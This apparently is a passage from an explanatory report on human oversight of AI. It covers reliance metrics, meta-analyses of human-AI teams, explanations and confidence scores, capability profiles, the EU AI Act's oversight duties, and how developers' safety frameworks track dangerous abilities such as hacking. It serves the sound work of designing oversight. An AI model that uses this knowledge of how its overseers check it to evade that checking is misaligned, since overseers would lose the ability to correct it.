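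$$\text{relative AI reliance} = \frac{\text{times the person switched to the AI's right answer}}{\text{times the person was wrong and the AI was right}}$$

$$\text{relative self-reliance} = \frac{\text{times the person kept their right answer}}{\text{times the person was right and the AI was wrong}}$$

Reliance on advice can be scored by the share of good advice a person accepts and the share of bad advice they reject. Someone who follows all advice scores 1 on the first measure and 0 on the second, and someone who ignores it all scores the reverse. A person can score high on both only by telling good advice from bad.

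Schemmer and colleagues tried the measures on 199 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. They chose the reviews so that the AI's advice was wrong half the time. Participants switched to the AI's answer in 30% of the cases where they were wrong and it was right, and kept their own answer in 72% of the cases where they were right and it was wrong. Another group, which also saw which words had influenced the AI, switched to its right answer in 39% of cases, a barely statistically significant improvement, and resisted wrong advice about as often.

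Applying these habits to the two tasks above gives a rough idea of what they cost. Suppose each task has two possible answers and the person's errors are independent of the AI's. On task A, both are right 71.25% of the time, only the AI is right 23.75% of the time, and only the person is right 3.75% of the time. A person who reviews the AI's answers as the first group did will be right with probability

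$$0.7125 + 0.2375 \times 0.296 + 0.0375 \times 0.719 = 0.81$$

The same calculation gives 70% for task B, and so about 75% overall, which is no improvement on where the person started. The second group's habits would give 77%. Assigning whole tasks still gives 85%, and perfect judgment of every case would give 94%.

People who know their subject may do better than this, because the participants had to spot fake hotel reviews, a task so hard that on their own they were right only about 55% of the time. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) also reports that researchers have hardly studied how well such measures carry over from one field to another.

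### Do people and AI do better together?

Experiments on human and AI teams have mostly found that AI helps people, but that the team does worse than the better of the two would alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published from January 2020 to June 2023. The same researchers' October 2026 update, *AutoAnalysis*, covers only generative AI and draws on 420 papers, nearly all of them new. The differences below are in standard deviations.

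| Comparison | 2024 analysis | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Team compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Team compared with the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |

In the 2024 analysis, human-AI teams outperformed both the people and the AI working alone by 0.46 standard deviations when the people were better at the task, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the AI. A person made the final decision in over 95% of the systems, so people who knew less than the AI had many chances to replace its right answers with wrong ones.

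The loss does not always occur. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that it disappeared in the 2024 analysis when the researchers looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023. It reappeared in the update, but that comparison rests on 171 of the 1,955 measured effects, because few experiments tested the AI alone. AI agents also did the searching and data extraction for the update, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

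Dividing the work looks more promising than having people review everything. The 2024 analysis included only three experiments that assigned separate subtasks to people and AI in advance, too few to show a clear gain. In the update, teams with some division of labour did better on both comparisons. This is what we would expect from the two-task example, but experiments that divide the work may also differ from the rest in other ways.

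Another approach is to combine independent answers from people and AI without asking anyone to judge the AI. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 realistic cases. Groups that included both people and AI models were more accurate than either alone. The AI's unfamiliar pattern of mistakes helped, because people and models made different errors, which tended to cancel out.

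### Confidence scores, explanations and practice

Developers often try to improve people's judgment by showing how confident the AI is or why it gave an answer. The 2024 analysis found that neither significantly changed how well teams performed. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) cites earlier studies in which a simple confidence indicator did help people decide when to rely on AI, so the effect may depend on the task. The experiments by Steyvers and colleagues suggest one reason team performance did not significantly improve. Better information about the AI's confidence improved people's estimates of its accuracy, but not their own answers.

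Explanations often make people follow the AI more without helping them see when it is wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the AI was wrong, people overruled it 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could easily be chance. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations that used examples were worse at resisting wrong advice than people who saw no explanation.

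*Follow Me, Everything Is Alright (or Not)* found the opposite trade-off in an experiment that tested explanations together with confidence scores on 126 people classifying images. Participants became better at keeping their own correct answers but worse at accepting the AI's correct ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on how often the AI is right. The 2026 update found larger gains over people working alone when a generative AI gave explanations, but those gains do not show that people became better at catching its errors.

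Asking people to commit to an answer before they see the AI's advice can reduce overreliance. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which this worked even when the AI gave explanations. But people may then cling to their first answer. Schemmer and colleagues think this could be why their participants accepted so little of the AI's correct advice.

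Experience alone may not help people much in judging when to trust an AI. Ventura and colleagues had 418 people in the UK rate an AI's predictions about 15 skin lesions. Some first learned that rotating or blurring an image could change the prediction. This warning had a small effect on how closely their case-by-case ratings matched the AI's performance, and no clear effect on their general trust in the system. The researchers also found no sign that people became better calibrated as they went along, but participants never learned which predictions were right, so they had little feedback to learn from.

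The set of 15 cases people saw explained about ten times as much of the variation in calibration as the introduction did. Ventura and colleagues take this as a sign that people noticed how good the predictions were. But the same result could occur even if people noticed nothing. If they rate every set at around 70%, those who happen to see a set with 70% accuracy will look well calibrated.

Practice with feedback has worked better. In Dreyfuss and Raux's delegation task, most participants assigned the work correctly after seeing the results of their choices, particularly when the AI was presented as less human-like. But the task had only two kinds of problem, far fewer than real jobs have.

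### Telling people where a system is weak

The most direct remedy is to publish the system's profile. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested a simple version on 225 people, who classified hotel reviews, satellite images or birds. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's answers along with its stated accuracy of 90%, and some also saw warnings on the kinds of item it did badly, such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of item". The researchers simulated the AI's answers, fixing its accuracy at 95% on 20 ordinary items, 40% on one group of five and 20% on another group of five.

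On the reviews, people who saw the warnings did better than people working alone by 6 to 22 percentage points, and on the birds by up to 16 points. They did not do significantly better than people who saw the AI's answers without warnings, but each group had only about 25 people. On the satellite images, people were already right about 90% of the time, and the AI made no clear difference.

The warnings helped most when people could do the task themselves. Participants could tell two kinds of woodpecker apart until they saw the AI's wrong answers, and the warnings restored their accuracy. When participants judged whether reviews were genuine or fake, the warnings did not help with the items they appeared on. Participants could have been right 80% of the time by reversing the answers of a model that was 20% accurate, but apparently they did not think of this or did not believe the figure. The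 warnings also usefully led people to rely more on the AI for items without one.

In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026), participants gave AI systems too little work even with full disclosure of the systems' quality. The paper suggests that they may have wanted control or worried about accountability.

Morris and colleagues want developers to put capability profiles in the documents they publish with each model. They also suggest tutorials that demonstrate a model's weaknesses, and models that decline tasks they do badly and recommend a better model. They concede that this information might confuse users. That has already happened on a small scale, when Stringham and colleagues taught people about GPT-3.5's weaknesses and those people's predictions about moral questions became much worse. Cabrera and colleagues recommend keeping warnings short, limiting them to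 common or serious failures, and making clear what the user should do.

Profiles also go out of date. Advice to keep visual puzzles away from Google's Gemini became outdated when Gemini 3 Pro scored above the human average. In the two-task example, suppose a new version is right 90% of the time on task B. Someone who follows the old profile still gets 85% accuracy, but giving the AI both tasks would raise that to 92.5%. A new version that loses an ability is worse, because people will have stopped checking that task. A profile should name the version and date it applies to, and developers should repeat the tests with every release.

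### What European law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of their own tendency to rely too much on the system's output, known as automation bias.

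The duty to make a system's limits understandable comes close to requiring a capability profile. But the article mentions only the error of trusting a system too much. An overseer who keeps overruling a system that is usually right also does harm, and in the experiments where AI was better than people, human involvement lowered accuracy on average. There are reasons other than accuracy to want a person in charge. Someone refused a job, for example, may want a person to answer for the decision. Still, having an overseer is weak evidence that the decisions are good.

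These rules do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the EU published the amendment, Regulation 2026/1744, nine days before that deadline. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. The EU wanted companies to have technical standards and guidelines before the requirements begin. Mills's *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (2026) reports that the human oversight duties have not changed.

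### Watching the peaks and the floor

AI developers also have to decide what to examine most closely. Companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have safety frameworks that set out how they will test for dangerous abilities and respond to them. Morris and colleagues observe that these frameworks concentrate on spikes in ability in critical areas, such as hacking or helping someone build a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. This is a sensible way to calibrate oversight, because these abilities could do the most damage.

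Morris and colleagues propose tracking the floor as well, because a complex attack needs several abilities and because a higher floor may make new dangerous peaks more likely. Suppose a company's alarm level for hacking is 70 out of 100. One model scores 60 for hacking, 50 for persuasion and 20 for planning. Its successor differs only in planning, where it scores 55. A test of hacking alone would show no change, but the new model may be much better at running an attack from start to finish.

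Tracking a model's floor cannot replace tracking its peaks, because the floor is what Coey calls a lagging indicator. Tracking the jaggedness index would not be enough either, because the index falls both when a model's weak abilities improve and when its strong ones get worse. The floor also depends on which tasks are included. If folding laundry is one of them, a model could improve at every skill an attacker needs without raising its floor. The proposal is still only theoretical.

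### Tasks on which nobody has tested the system

Every profile has gaps, and an overseer will eventually face a task that falls in one. The system's record on tasks with similar demands is a reasonable starting point. But when Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues made predictions this way for new benchmarks, the results were not accurate enough to justify skipping checks where mistakes have serious consequences.

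Some systems can also flag unfamiliar cases. The skin-lesion system in the study by Ventura and colleagues had a reliability score based on how consistently the model processed an image compared with similar training images. In one case the melanoma score was 98 out of 100 but the reliability score was only 11, so a doctor should be wary of that prediction. A high reliability score is less informative, because a model can still be wrong about familiar cases.

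Adding a human reviewer does not always solve the problem. *Confirmation bias* cites a 2021 study of three tasks in which people working with AI did no better than the AI alone on cases unlike its training data.

The overseer can instead treat the first uses as a test and check every result. A system that is right less than 90% of the time has less than a 5% chance of getting 29 results in a row right, so such a run is fairly good evidence that the system is at least 90% accurate. Showing that it meets a higher standard takes a much longer run.

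| Accuracy the task requires | Checked successes in a row |
|---|---|
| 90% | 29 |
| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |

These figures assume that the reviewer can recognise an error and that later work will resemble the test. The second assumption is riskier. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish random errors from systematic ones, which affect particular kinds of case. A system that always misreads handwritten invoices can pass a test of typed ones. The trial should therefore include unusual cases. The overseer should keep checking a random sample afterwards and repeat the trial when the developer releases a new version.

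Agents need an extra precaution. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) points out that most research on trust concerns systems that recommend or inform. When an agent sends an email or changes a file, the user must also judge whether it should have acted at all. During a trial, an agent can draft the email and leave a person to send it. If nobody can check the work or undo the damage, the overseer cannot run the trial safely and should not give the system the task.
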